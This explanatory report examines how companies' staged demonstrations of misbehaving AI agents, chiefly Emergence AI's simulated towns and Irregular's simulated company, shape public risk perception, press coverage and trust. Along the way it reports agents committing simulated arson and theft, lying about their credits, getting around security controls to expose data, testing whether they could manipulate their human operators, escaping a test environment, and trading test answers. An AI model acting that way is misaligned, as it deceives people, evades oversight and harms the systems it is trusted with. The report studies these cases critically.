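# How companies' demonstrations of misbehaving AI agents affect public risk perception and trust

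## What vendor demonstrations are and how an audience can respond to them

In May 2026 the start-up Emergence AI published *Emergence World*, a simulation in which AI agents committed hundreds of virtual crimes. As a remedy, the company recommended safety controls backed by mathematical proof, an approach it also promotes in *Building Verified Autonomous Systems for Mission-Critical AI*. People who learn of such a test may come away with a more accurate view of the risk, a better opinion of the company, or a general distrust of anyone who warns about AI.

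An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to take actions over many steps, with little human direction. It may read a company's files, run programs, send messages and deal with other agents. A vendor demonstration is a staged test or simulation of AI misbehaviour, published by a company with a commercial interest in how people receive it. Because it is staged, it differs from an incident, in which an agent does something nobody planned to a system outside the test. For example, Brangham and Norris reported for the American broadcaster PBS in August 2026 that hundreds of OpenAI's agents had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, another AI company (*Artificial intelligence agents going rogue fuel calls for regulation*). A person who doubts a particular demonstration may therefore accept that agents misbehave, but question how often they do it, how badly, and whether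 this test is any guide.

### Who publishes the warnings, and what each gains from alarm

Governance vendors, the companies that sell products or services for monitoring, securing or restricting AI agents, have the most obvious interest in publicizing agents' misbehavior. VentureBeat's *Microsoft says ungoverned AI agents could become corporate double agents* reported the company's warning alongside its launch of Agent 365, a system for watching and controlling agents, at $15 per user per month. A vendor can also use another firm's test to promote its own product. Aguardic, which sells controls for agents, wrote about an experiment by the security firm Irregular. It fairly told readers that this was a laboratory test and not a real breach, and added that "every one of these failures was preventable" with the right controls in place.

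Alarm helps a vendor only up to a point, though, because a customer who concludes that agents are too dangerous to use does not need software to supervise them. The vendor wants a buyer who is worried but still plans to use agents. Gray Swan's *AI Agents That Do What They're Told* addresses this buyer in its sales copy, which warns of damage that nobody notices until too late and then promises to keep agents in line "without slowing them down".

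Model developers, the companies that build and sell the underlying AI models, have more mixed interests. Frightening results can put off customers and bring on regulation, but they can also make a model look powerful or its maker look candid. Which effect prevails depends partly on who shapes the coverage. When Brangham asked the AI researcher Gary Marcus about the Hugging Face break-in, Marcus acknowledged that the systems were getting stronger but focused on OpenAI's failure to contain and monitor them, which is publicity a developer is unlikely to want.

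Evaluation firms paid by AI developers have conflicting incentives. Public worry about agents raises demand for their testing, but a harsh verdict on a client's model may lose them that client. Irregular's founders, for example, told Calcalist, an Israeli business newspaper, that they have revenue from OpenAI and Anthropic. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) describes one evaluator's rules: it charges a fair market price, refuses any payment that depends on the outcome, and keeps staff with a financial interest in a company away from that company's evaluation. These rules address payment for a particular result, but the firm still has a commercial interest in being hired again.

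Universities and government testers, such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), have no monitoring product to sell. They can still gain from alarm, because attention brings grants, budgets and access to ministers, but that gain doesn't depend on a customer choosing their remedy. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers might lose control of their agents, is in a similar position. It is funded by donations, including some from AISI, and has taken no money from AI companies, though it does use large amounts of free access to their models. Testers can do without a company's money more easily than without its goodwill, because they need the owner's permission to test an unreleased model.

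One company often fits two of these categories. Apollo Research (2026) announced in January that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose alongside profit. It raised money from investors and set up a separate team to sell safety products, beginning with agent monitoring. It also reserved "mission seats" on its board for directors independent of the company and its funders. Apollo Research's *Reducing the risk of misaligned AI* now presents the firm's evaluations of unreleased models and its monitoring product, Watcher, on a single page. Gray Swan sells one tool that attacks agents and another that restrains them. It also lists the safety reports its research has informed, which cover models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Irregular tests models for developers and, according to its *Introducing Frontier AI Security*, is building defensive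 systems with $80 million in funding.

AI developers have also moved into agent security. OpenAI (2026) announced in March that it was buying Promptfoo, which finds security weaknesses in AI systems, to build Promptfoo's technology into its platform for running agents. A developer that sells oversight of agents benefits somewhat from worry about agents, including the agents it makes.

A vendor's tests can be accurate despite its conflict of interest. A firm that has spent years watching agents fail is well placed both to describe the failures and to build something that catches them, so its expertise and its conflict of interest come from the same experience. When a news report calls a source "researchers", or even an "independent evaluator", readers therefore still don't know what that source stands to gain.

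### Risk perception, calibration and trust

Risk perception is a person's judgement of how likely and how severe a harm is. *Watch who you trust!*, a review of research on the risks of online government services, distinguishes the perceived probability of loss from the actual probability. Calibration is how closely a person's judgement matches the harm's actual likelihood and severity. A demonstration that makes people more afraid changes their risk perception, but it improves their calibration only if they were not afraid enough before.

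A researcher needs to know how often the misbehaviour occurs across all comparable runs or deployments, including those that nobody reports. Demonstrations seldom give this base rate. Irregular's *Emergent Cyber Behavior*, for instance, summarises its results by stating that agents attacked the systems around them "in a meaningful fraction of runs", without giving the fraction.

Trust is a willingness to rely on someone without being sure of the result. *Communicating Risk in the Age of Misinformation*, a review of research on risk communication, divides it into expectations of competence, honesty and benevolence. An audience can judge these separately. People may think a security firm is competent, for example, but also that it exaggerates. Trust matters here because most people cannot examine the hazard themselves. *The Effect of Social Trust on Citizens' Health Risk Perception*, a study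 of people living near a petrochemical complex, makes the general point that people who lack the knowledge to judge a technical risk have to rely on others who can.

### Three responses, measured separately

Suppose that a researcher questions an office manager before and after she reads about a vendor demonstration. The respondent and her answers are invented.

| Question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
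| Of 100 companies using AI agents, how many will have an agent leak confidential data this year? | 5 | 20 |
| How far do you trust this company to be honest about AI risk? (1 to 7) | 5 | 3 |
| How likely are you to recommend its monitoring product? (1 to 7) | 3 | 5 |

After a demonstration, a viewer can consistently see more danger, trust the company less and want its product more. She may suspect that the company picked its most lurid result, but still believe there is some truth in it and know of no other product that would help. If researchers asked only about trust, the demonstration would look like a failure for the vendor, and if they asked only about the product, it would look like a success. To measure "favour for the vendor", they therefore need at least two questions, one about the company's character and one about what the respondent would buy.

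The table doesn't show whether her view is now more accurate, because it doesn't include the real rate of such leaks. If 18 companies in 100 suffer one, her error has shrunk from 13 percentage points to 2. If only 6 do, it has grown from 1 point to 14. To attribute any of the change to the demonstration, the researcher would also have to randomly assign other people to read something unrelated, since opinions about AI also shift with the news.

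The table also doesn't show whether she has become cynical. Cynicism is distrust of all warnings or sources, whatever their evidence, but her lower opinion of one company may be a sensible response to that company. To find out, the researcher must show her other warnings, some sound and some unsound, and see which she believes. Research on false news already has a method for this. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, pooled data from 67 articles in which 194,438 participants rated the accuracy of true and false news, and computed two scores. Discernment is the average rating of true items minus the average rating of false ones. Scepticism bias is how far the ratings of true items fall below the top of the scale, minus how far the ratings of false items rise above the bottom.

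Our respondent rates how much she believes warnings on a scale from 0 to 1. Before the demonstration, she gives sound warnings 0.7 and unsound ones 0.3. Her discernment is the difference, 0.4, and her bias is zero because she underrates sound warnings as much as she overrates unsound ones. Afterwards, her ratings fall to 0.5 and 0.1. Her discernment is still 0.4, but her bias toward disbelief is now 0.4. She believes all warnings less but distinguishes sound from unsound ones as well as before. If both ratings fell to 0.1, her discernment would be zero, and only that result should be called cynicism without qualification.

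Experiments on misinformation have found such scores moving together. *The Misinformation Susceptibility Test (MIST)* reports that people who played a game that teaches disinformation tricks became better at spotting false news but also more distrustful, by about the same amount, and their overall discernment did not significantly improve. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) tested fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Belief in both false and accurate information declined. The size of this side effect is uncertain, because a study's design can itself produce general scepticism, for example by showing people more false items than true ones, as *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*,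 a consensus statement of the American Psychological Association, suggests. A survey that showed respondents five dubious AI warnings and one good one could have the same effect.

### Scepticism and cynicism

People who give the same low rating may disbelieve for different reasons. In *Constructive Skepticism, Dysfunctional Cynicism?*, Quiring, Ziegele and colleagues (2021) distinguish sceptics of the news media from cynics. Sceptics criticise the media's performance, thinking that journalists sometimes exaggerate, and they check other sources. Cynics reject the media altogether because they assume bad motives, such as a wish to manipulate the public. In a representative German survey, cynicism was associated with lower trust in the media and scepticism with higher trust. The survey cannot show which causes which, but it does show that people can be critical of the media and still trust it.

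Other researchers disagree about how to measure scepticism and cynicism. *Media Cynicism, Media Skepticism and Automatic Media Trust* criticises separate scales because they allow a person to score high on both, which seems illogical if a sceptic weighs evidence and a cynic refuses to. *Two Forms of Media Distrust*, published in June 2026, defends the distinction and attributes the inconsistent findings about trust and news use to studies that combined the two.

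The distinction between media sceptics and media cynics needs adjusting for vendor demonstrations. A governance vendor does have a commercial motive, so suspicion of motive, which marks the media cynic, is not enough to identify a cynic here. The distinction has to depend on what the reader does next. A sceptic asks for the failure rate and the test conditions, and would change her mind if the answer were good. A cynic rejects the demonstration because of the motive, and suspects the same motive in METR and AISI, which have no monitoring product to sell. A questionnaire could separate the two by asking what evidence would persuade the respondent, and by including a warning from a source that sells nothing.

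### Who is listening

The general public has the least information for judging a demonstration. Most people encounter one through a headline or a few minutes of television, and can check little beyond what the report tells them about the source. Sometimes the report includes useful details, as when the Irish Examiner's *'Exploit every vulnerability'* told readers that Irregular works with OpenAI and Anthropic. People can act by using or avoiding AI products and by voting, but very few will ever buy agent monitoring, so for them "favour for the vendor" means little more than a good opinion of it.

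Corporate buyers can look inside their own systems. Microsoft's *Secure agentic AI for your Frontier Transformation* (2026) lists questions that the company hears from security and technology chiefs: how to track all their agents, how to know what the agents are doing, and whether they have the right access. A seller has reason to choose questions that its product addresses, but a buyer can investigate these itself by inspecting its logs or running a trial. The need for such products may well be real. *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society* (Angelo, 2026) cites a Deloitte survey in which only 21% of companies reported mature governance of agent risks. A frightened buyer can spend money the same month, so purchases and trials are better evidence of how buyers respond than their opinions are.

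Journalists can question the company, call an outside expert and read whatever the testers release. Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) released the prompts, logs and configurations for *Emergence World*, which a specialist reporter could go through, though most ordinary readers won't. Reporters can also find evidence that no company staged. Reuters documented thousands of agents, believed to be OpenAI's, trading test answers on an abandoned German wiki, and volunteers who then searched for similar sites kept finding more (Axios, *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web*, 2026). Most of what the public can know depends on what journalists decide to check and whether they mention who profits.

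Policymakers, unlike the other audiences, can require companies to disclose incidents and can have a body such as AISI run its own tests. They also depend on records that others compile. OECD's *AI Agents Commit Virtual Arson and Self-Deletion in Long-Term Simulation* (2026) is an entry in the incident monitor of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Its AI-generated text classes the Emergence simulation as an "AI Incident", on the ground that the agents did real harm to a virtual community. The monitor carries a disclaimer that its contents are not the OECD's official view, but an official who counted the incidents in it would still be including a company's simulation.

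### Where the evidence comes from

No known study isolates the effect of a governance vendor's demonstration on any of these audiences. Most of the relevant evidence comes from research on health warnings, advertising and computer security, and from polls about AI in general.

Each field differs from vendor demonstrations in an important way. Health campaigns often concern dangers whose frequency is well established, and the warning often comes from a public agency with nothing to sell. People who see an advertisement know what it is, whereas a demonstration may reach them as research or news. Security studies are closer in subject, but many of them test whether people will protect their own accounts and devices, which is a smaller step than buying a system to supervise a company's agents. Polls about AI measure what people think of the technology after everything they have heard, so researchers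 cannot use them to isolate the effect of one demonstration.

Researchers who study false news can also rely on fact-checkers to have established which items are false. Warnings about agents have not been checked in this way. Until someone measures how often agents misbehave, a researcher can show that a demonstration changed people's estimates of the risk, but not whether it made them more accurate. Research in neighbouring fields provides evidence that audiences react and of the direction the reaction tends to take, but not of how large it will be when the speaker sells agent monitoring.

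## How a demonstration is built and reaches the news

Several news stories quote the report on *Emergence World* that Emergence AI published on its website. The company's longer technical paper adds the agents' instructions, the wording of their tools and the limits of the results, but few of those details reached the public.

### Inside the simulated towns

The company ran five simulated towns for up to 15 days, with ten agents in each. Four of the towns each used a single model for all their agents: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast or OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. The fifth town mixed all four models. Every town had the same ten roles, more than 40 places to visit, New York's weather, live news and over 120 tools. A tool here is a command an agent can issue, such as sending a message, casting a vote or hugging a neighbour.

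At the start of each turn, the software gave the agent new instructions listing its role, memories, relationships and needs. One need was energy, which drained constantly. Recharging cost credits, and each agent began with three. It could get more by persuading the others that its achievements deserved a grant, asking for gifts, or stealing. Agents could also propose laws, which passed with 70% approval. An agent died if its energy reached zero or if the others voted to remove it.

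The crime counts below come from the website report, and the survival figures and confirmed lies from the paper.

| Model in the town | Recorded crimes | Agents alive at the end | Confirmed lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0, within four days | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0, within seven days | 0 |
| All four mixed | 352 | 3 | 12 |

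The paper defines a crime as a successful punch, theft of credits or arson. Verdict, a business technology site, reported that Gemini's total included 507 physical conflicts and 111 arsons. The mixed town's total is less certain. The website report puts it at 352, but the paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237, and the company doesn't explain the gap. The paper also gives two different counts of the fires set by one agent, Flora, with 28 in one passage and 56 in another.

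Grok's agents committed crimes no more often than Gemini's while they were alive, although news coverage presented Grok's town as the worst offender. Both towns averaged about 46 crimes a day, and crimes made up 4.6% of agents' actions in Grok's town and 5.3% in Gemini's. The big difference was that Grok's agents died. Crime alone doesn't explain the deaths, since Gemini's agents all survived, and GPT-5-mini's died out after two crimes because they neglected to keep themselves alive.

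Claude's record of no crime also depends on not counting lies as crimes. To look for lies, the company had a Gemini model read all 70,489 logged actions and flag suspicious ones, then checked the flags against the simulation's records. Claude's town had the most confirmed lies. Typically, an agent announced that it had no credits and would shut down without a gift, when the ledger showed that it still had some. Claude's town was not the most honest, although the count exaggerates the difference between towns, because a lie told to five neighbours counts as five and Grok's agents had only four days to lie.

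### The choices that made crime possible

Agents could burn buildings because the company gave them a tool for it. The tool's description called arson an extreme criminal act but told agents to "use it only if your character is driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". A language model playing a character was therefore told that arson was prohibited except when the character had one of these motives. According to the paper, the company included the three criminal tools to create "genuine moral dilemmas".

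Other instructions were contradictory too. Agents had a need called Influence, which they could satisfy by getting laws passed, writing good blog posts, or asserting "social dominance" through physical acts that ranged from hugs to punches. In the same passage, the company warned them that violence was criminal. It told the conflict mediator agent to "manufacture productive conflict" and listed physical confrontations among the methods. It told the intelligence specialist to take what it could, and Flora, the resource strategist, to win loyalty or destabilise rivals.

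These instructions make some of the strangest results less surprising. An agent called Mira, whose role was to run social experiments and engineer outcomes, began testing whether its public posts could manipulate the humans running the simulation. The website report presents this as a reversal that nobody explicitly programmed. The software also urged all the agents to hug, kiss and flirt, offered "romantic partner" as a relationship label, and let agents vote to permanently remove each other. Mira and Flora formed a couple, and Mira cast the deciding vote for its own removal, which the company called the first recorded case of an AI agent choosing to "self-terminate".

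Still, the agents in Claude's town had the same tools and roles, and never punched anyone. The instructions can explain why crime was available and sometimes attractive, but not why some models committed so much more of it than others. Including such tools also makes sense, because a researcher can't test whether an agent will break a rule unless the agent is able to break it. Real workplaces give conflicting instructions too, such as when a manager demands results by Friday and a policy forbids the quickest way to get them. The weakness is that the company didn't vary the instructions. If it had removed the line about revenge and chaos, or stopped rewarding punches with influence, it could have measured how many of the 683 crimes depended on them.

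The company ran each town "several times", without giving the number, and published figures from one run that it considered representative. It reports that the totals varied between runs but the general pattern held. A single run can show that a behaviour occurs but not how common it is, so the paper states that it does not rank the models.

The choice of models is another reason not to rank them. The company picked cheaper versions because running ten agents for 15 days uses a lot of computing. It describes them as matched by cost, but Claude Sonnet was Anthropic's mid-range model, a step above Haiku, its smallest, while the Gemini and GPT models came from their makers' budget ranges. The Grok model was a "non-reasoning" version, which answers without first working through a problem at length. The paper acknowledges that the companies' best models might have behaved differently.

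### The remedy the company recommended

Emergence AI's *Building the verified control layer enterprise infrastructure depends on* presents the company as a supplier of software that keeps business agents within proven limits. Its flagship product, the Orchestrator, coordinates several agents. Emergence AI warns on its research laboratory's page that "the window for safe autonomous AI is closing".

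After the simulation, it recommended formal verification, which means proving mathematically that software always meets a stated condition. In the simulated town, a verified gate could sit between the agent and the arson tool and block the command regardless of the agent's goals. The idea is sensible, and the paper supports it with earlier mathematical results on the limits of training and filtering. One implies that if a model has any chance of producing a behaviour, a suitable prompt can elicit it.

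However, the experiment did not test the remedy, because none of the five towns had a verified gate on the criminal tools. The study therefore cannot show how well such a gate works or what useful actions it would block. A gate also wouldn't have stopped the lies in Claude's town, because the agents told them with the ordinary messaging tools they needed for everything else.

The paper recommends verification as one layer of protection, along with better training, oversight and monitoring. Satya Nitta, then the company's chief executive, made a much stronger claim to Verdict, saying that "no amount of model-level guardrails" would keep such systems predictable over time. Ten Claude agents had just gone 15 days without a recorded crime, with no safeguard of the kind he was proposing. That result counts somewhat against his claim but doesn't refute it, because the claim covers all systems over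 long periods.

Nitta also said it was "particularly concerning" that well-behaved agents became less predictable among agents built on other models. The website report says that Claude's agents turned to intimidation and theft in the mixed town, but they did so only three times in 8,168 actions. One agent made a threat and committed two thefts, all against Flora, which had twice burned down that agent's home. The crime rate of Grok's agents fell from 4.6% of actions in their own town to 0.4% in the mixed one. On these figures, mixing the models reduced crime by Grok's agents far more than it increased crime by Claude's. The report mentions that mixing models might restrain disorder, but it presents the corruption of Claude's agents as its leading lesson.

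### Irregular's simulated company

For a test published in March 2026, Irregular built a fictional company and gave AI agents ordinary office tasks there. In some runs, the agents got around the company's security controls and exposed information they should have protected.

The venture capital firms Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures led the group of investors that funded Irregular, whose clients include OpenAI and Anthropic. Those clients would prefer their models to look safe, while the investors stand to gain if businesses decide they need protection from AI agents.

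The testers did not tell the agents to attack anything, but they did tell the agent in charge to have the others find creative ways around obstacles. A human employee would usually understand that this doesn't include breaking into the company's own systems, so it matters that the agents broke in anyway. But this kind of pressure probably made the behaviour more frequent. To find out by how much, a researcher would have to run the same tasks without the pressure and compare the rates.

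The Irish Examiner began its headline with the words "Exploit every vulnerability". A reader who saw nothing else could not tell whether a person or an agent had given that order. The answer greatly changes what the test means, because the agents were obedient if a person gave it. Readers also needed to know how often the agents misbehaved, but no headline writer could have told them because Irregular had not published a rate.

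### What the headlines kept

Journalists covering *Emergence World* had more information available. In its website report, Emergence AI disclosed that arson was among the tools, that the figures came from one run, and that it did "not present these as causal claims about the underlying models". Angelo left out all three points in Fortune. He reported the counts accurately and noted that this was "just a simulation", but the headline called Claude "the safest", a judgment about the models that the company had declined to make.

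Emergence AI's list of coverage includes more dramatic headlines, such as The Independent's claim that "Elon Musk's Grok destroyed the world" and a newsletter's "Grok killed a whole town in 4 days". Musk had no part in the experiment, but using his name made a test of agents into a story about a famous man. Desmarais (2026), in *AI agents turned to theft, intimidation and collapse in simulated worlds*, wrote that agents "left alone" had descended into theft and death. No human supervised the agents, but they were hardly left alone, because every turn began with instructions that urged them to act and warned that they would lose energy and influence if they were passive.

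Verdict's headline, "Autonomous AI needs safeguards beyond model-level guardrails, study finds", was calmer but may have been the most useful to the company. The study found that agents broke rules in a simulation. The company interpreted this as showing a need for a different kind of safeguard, which it sells.

Gizmodo's *Researchers Put AI Models in Charge of a Simulated Society* handled this better. It pointed out, with some sarcasm, that Emergence offered the solution it recommended. It also noted that the experiment didn't seem to define a crime, although its own headline still said that Grok had overseen "a crime spree". Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* asked in its headline whether agents would do the same in the real world, so people who read only the headline would at least know that the question was open.

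Accounts of the experiment became less accurate as outlets borrowed from one another. IBTimes UK's *Grok AI Caused Total Societal Collapse in Just Four Days* took Nitta's remarks from Fortune and other details from Gizmodo. It also described a viral Instagram video claiming that Grok had "killed everyone". In fact, the town's inhabitants were ten agents all run by Grok, and they could die only by running out of energy or losing a vote.

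Emergence AI's *Emergence coverage*, a collection of press clippings, lists 47 pieces about the simulation, including stories from The Guardian, Vice and the BBC World Service. It lists 17 on the launch of CRAFT, the company's data product, and five on the launch of the Orchestrator. This comparison somewhat overstates the simulation's appeal, because the products came out in 2024 and 2025, when the company was less well known. The company's new Indian laboratory and its partnership with the telecoms group e& each received 31 pieces, but those were mostly business stories, whereas the simulation reached people who don't usually read about enterprise software.

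In September 2026 the company released a second study, which produced another 42 pieces. It found that agents talking among themselves had developed shorthand and new meanings for words, until people couldn't understand up to half of their messages. Euronews' *AI chatbots developed a secret language that baffled humans, study says* (2026) made this sound like a conspiracy, but people who work together also develop jargon that outsiders can't follow, usually without meaning to hide anything. The Guardian's headline, which described a "surreal" dialect of poetic language and technology jargon, was closer to the finding. The first simulation was still getting coverage in late November, when Yetman (2026) wrote in *Researchers Left AI Agents In A Simulation Without Supervision* that some models had made stable homes while others "burned it all to the ground".

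### How the simulation became an official incident

The OECD's incident monitor, which draws on news articles, listed the simulation twice. The second entry, *Grok AI Causes Total Societal Collapse in Simulation* (2026), has the same classification as the earlier one on virtual arson, so anyone counting incidents could count this single experiment twice.

The later entry also reports that Claude and Gemini "maintained order", although Gemini's town had 683 recorded crimes, more than any other. This description may come from confusing order with survival, since only Claude's and Gemini's towns kept all their agents alive. The entry lists the type of harm as "Physical (death)", although only simulated agents died. Its justification for calling the simulation an incident includes earlier, unrelated real-world misuse of Grok, such as hate speech.

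An analyst who downloads many entries will probably sort them by category without reading each disclaimer, and so treat a company's staged test as data about harm.

### Where the exaggeration enters

Kasperson, Renn, Slovic and colleagues (1988) offered a general account of such changes in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, to explain why some hazards that experts consider minor cause great public concern while more serious ones attract little. In their framework, an event produces signals, such as reports, figures and pictures. Scientists, newsrooms, public agencies and groups of friends act as "amplification stations", which strengthen some signals and weaken others as they pass them on. The effect depends on how much information there is, how much people dispute it, how dramatic it is and what its words and images symbolise.

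People then act on the version that reaches them. They may stop buying a product, sue its maker or demand regulation, and the consequences can spread to companies unconnected with the event. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, for example, caused few if any deaths but was enormously expensive for the whole nuclear industry.

*Emergence World* fits the framework well. Coverage was plentiful and full of love, arson and death, and Musk's name gave the story a symbolic meaning that the experiment lacked. The same coverage weakened other signals by giving Gemini's higher crime total less prominence than Grok's extinction and barely mentioning the lies in Claude's town.

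The framework is better at describing such episodes afterwards than at predicting which ones will grow. The word "amplification" also suggests that there was a correct level of concern at the start, which nobody can determine without a base rate.

*The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths, Boivin and colleagues, 2014) measured how much exaggeration journalists add to health research and how much they repeat from press releases. The study compared 462 press releases from 20 British universities with the scientific papers behind them and the 668 news stories that resulted. It looked for three kinds of exaggeration: advice that went beyond the paper's, a claim of cause where the paper had found only a correlation, and a conclusion about humans drawn from research on animals.

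| Kind of exaggeration | Press releases that contained it | News stories that contained it when the release did | News stories that contained it when the release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Cause from correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Humans from animals | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Journalists added some exaggeration themselves, but exaggeration was far more common in the news when the university's press release already contained it. The study cannot prove that the press releases caused it, since press officers and reporters may both be prone to exaggerate certain topics. Still, the exaggeration in a news story may have started in the press release, so it is worth checking the release before blaming the reporter.

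The company and the press both contributed to the exaggerated coverage of *Emergence World*. The company described "crimes" and "self-termination", and warned that a safe agent could "learn" bad behaviour from its neighbours. Newspapers and social media added the claims that Grok had destroyed the world and killed its inhabitants. The company also supplied caveats, but reporters often left them out. Sumner and colleagues found little evidence that exaggerated press releases attracted more coverage, so a company might not lose coverage by being more careful. That finding may not apply here, because they studied university press releases about diet and disease. A simulation is more likely to make the news if it is described as two agents falling in love and burning down a town.

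### Whether "rogue" is the right word

Journalists often describe agents like these as "rogue". PBS used the word in the title of its report on the Hugging Face break-in, and Axios used it for the agents that traded test answers on a wiki. In ordinary English, a rogue employee or state rejects authority and pursues its own ends. Critics object that the word misdescribes the staged tests. Irregular's agents were trying to finish their assigned work, though by unacceptable means. The agents in *Emergence World* used tools the company gave them, and some had roles that called for conflict. Calling them rogue shifts attention from the people who wrote the instructions to the software that followed them.

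The objection is part of a wider argument about language. In *Talking about Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2024) warns that words such as "knows" and "believes" can lead people to credit these systems with more human-like minds than they have. He would still allow such words, because they are often a convenient shorthand among people who understand how the systems work. Most newspaper readers don't have that understanding, and a headline has no room to provide it.

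There is also a good case for describing the agents' behaviour in ordinary words. The agents did break rules, and nobody had told them to burn down the library. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in *The Intentional Stance* (1987) that we can often predict what a complicated system will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals. A chess player facing a computer does better by asking what it is trying to achieve than by thinking about its circuits. Similarly, an office manager can use the information that an agent "tried to get around" a security rule. Telling her that "the system generated an unauthorised sequence of tool calls" would be no more accurate for her purposes, and it would make the event sound like a minor fault.

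A writer can keep the ordinary verbs and drop words that imply a motive or a rebellion. For example, "An agent stole credits from another agent in a simulation, using a tool the company had provided" tells the reader who did what and who made it possible. Emergence AI uses "rogue" sparingly in its paper, for a malicious agent that researchers might introduce to see how the others respond. For the behaviour it observed, it prefers the less dramatic word "drift".

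## How much a seller's demonstration proves

One accurate example from a test proves that an agent can behave a certain way, but it doesn't show how often agents do so. To show that the behaviour is common in use, a researcher needs its base rate, which means also counting the runs in which the behaviour didn't occur. People who become more worried after a demonstration may be responding sensibly or overreacting, depending on how much the demonstration reveals about frequency.

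### One example proves that something can happen

If a supplier claims that its agents never make unauthorised payments, one unauthorised payment disproves it. A company that gave an agent access to its bank account because of that promise should reconsider without waiting for statistics.

But the example has to be genuine, which can be hard to establish when the misbehaviour consists of words. When Emergence AI checked the 81 actions that an AI classifier had flagged as deceptive, it confirmed 39 as lies. It rejected 14, some of them because the classifier had mistaken an agent's truthful report of a theft or fire for a fabrication. It could not check 17 others, and it set aside the last 11 because they belonged to experiments in which Claude's agents used deception as a method. Counting offers would also overstate the corruption. Grok's agents made about 25 offers to trade favours for votes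 and five offers of bribes, but across all five towns only two vote trades went through, and no bribes.

A genuine example also proves only that the behaviour can happen under the test's conditions. Flora's fires show that an agent will sometimes burn down a building when it has an arson tool and a role that rewards destabilising rivals, but an agent that processes invoices has neither.

### What a single run shows about frequency

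All ten of Grok's agents died in the run that Emergence AI published. If this run was a random draw from all the runs the company could have made, one collapse in one run gives a 95% confidence interval for the collapse rate of 2.5% to 100%. The upper limit is 100% because a town that always collapses would produce this result. The lower limit is 2.5% because, at any lower rate, a single run would have less than a 2.5% chance of collapsing, and statisticians conventionally exclude rates that make the result so unlikely.

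Claude's town survived its published run, so the same method gives a collapse rate between 0% and 97.5%. That interval overlaps almost completely with Grok's, so nobody could conclude from these two runs alone that Grok's towns collapse more often than Claude's.

The company has more evidence than this, because it ran each town "several times" and found the same general pattern. If Grok's town collapsed in five out of five runs, the interval narrows to between 48% and 100%. If it collapsed in ten out of ten, the interval narrows to between 69% and 100%. The company didn't say how many runs it did, which makes its finding less convincing than it may deserve to be.

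The sample size should be counted in runs rather than crimes, even with 683 crimes in Gemini's town, because crimes in the same town are not independent of one another. The agents remember what their neighbours did, so one theft can start a feud that leads to many more crimes. In the mixed town, Emergence AI attributes 216 of 237 crimes to two agents, Flora and Mira.

Statisticians can estimate how much such clustering shrinks a sample. If a run contains *n* actions, and *ρ* is the correlation between any two actions in the same run, the number of independent observations that the run is worth is

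*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*).

Gemini's agents took roughly 12,900 actions. If the correlation between actions in the same run were only 0.01, they would provide about as much information as 99 independent actions. If it were 0.1, they would provide about as much as ten. The true correlation depends on how much runs differ from one another, so nobody can estimate it from a single run. The 683 crimes in that town are therefore weak evidence of what would happen in another.

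News-based lists of incidents, such as the OECD's, can't provide the missing base rate either, because journalists rarely write about agents that work as intended.

### How far a reader should change her mind

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives the right size for a change of mind. It is easiest to use with odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false).

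Suppose an agent's failure is either common, occurring in 20% of runs, or rare, occurring in 1%. A reader thinks there is a 20% chance that it is common, which is odds of 1 to 4. The vendor then picks one run at random, and it is a failure. This result is 20 times as likely if the failure is common, so her odds become 20 to 4, or 5 to 1. She should now think there is an 83% chance that the failure is common.

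Now suppose the vendor makes 50 runs and publishes a failure whenever it finds at least one. If failures are common, it will almost certainly find one. If they are rare, the chance is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. Publication is therefore only about two and a half times as likely when failures are common as when they are rare, so the reader's estimate of the probability that they are common should rise from 20% to just 39%. With 300 runs, the vendor would probably find a failure in either case, so publication should hardly change the reader's estimate.

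| Runs the vendor made | Chance of a failure to publish, if common | Chance of a failure to publish, if rare | Reader's new probability of "common" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1% | 83% |
| 10 | 89% | 10% | 70% |
| 50 | Over 99.9% | 39% | 39% |
| 300 | Over 99.9% | 95% | 21% |

The vendor could publish exactly the same transcript in every row, but it had to look harder for the failure in some rows than in others.

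The example assumes that only two failure rates are possible, that the runs are independent, that the failure is genuine, and that the vendor publishes one failure without saying how many others there were. It also assumes that the reader knows the number of runs, which she usually doesn't. If she thought 1, 50 and 300 runs equally likely, her probability should rise to about 29%. This is closer to the bottom of the table than the top because a vendor that made many runs is more likely to have found a failure to publish.

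A count of failed runs would help her far more than the transcript does. If the vendor reported one failure in 50 runs, her probability that failures are common should fall below 0.1%, and if it reported ten, that probability should rise above 99.9%.

### Why scepticism can force a seller to disclose

Readers might protect themselves by assuming the worst about whatever a seller leaves out. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, showed that this works perfectly under certain conditions. In his model, a salesman earns more if the buyer buys more, and he can report or conceal each piece of data he has about a product but cannot lie. The buyer suspects that anything he conceals is unfavourable, so he discloses everything that matters to her decision.

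A governance vendor benefits from alarming test results. Four vendors might each test a different agent in 50 runs and find 20, 10, 5 and 1 failures. If they all kept their counts secret, buyers would assume that each had found the average, nine. The vendors with 20 and 10 failures would gain by publishing. Buyers would then assume that the two silent vendors had found three failures on average, so the vendor with five would publish too. Only the vendor with one failure would stay silent, and buyers would infer its result from its silence.

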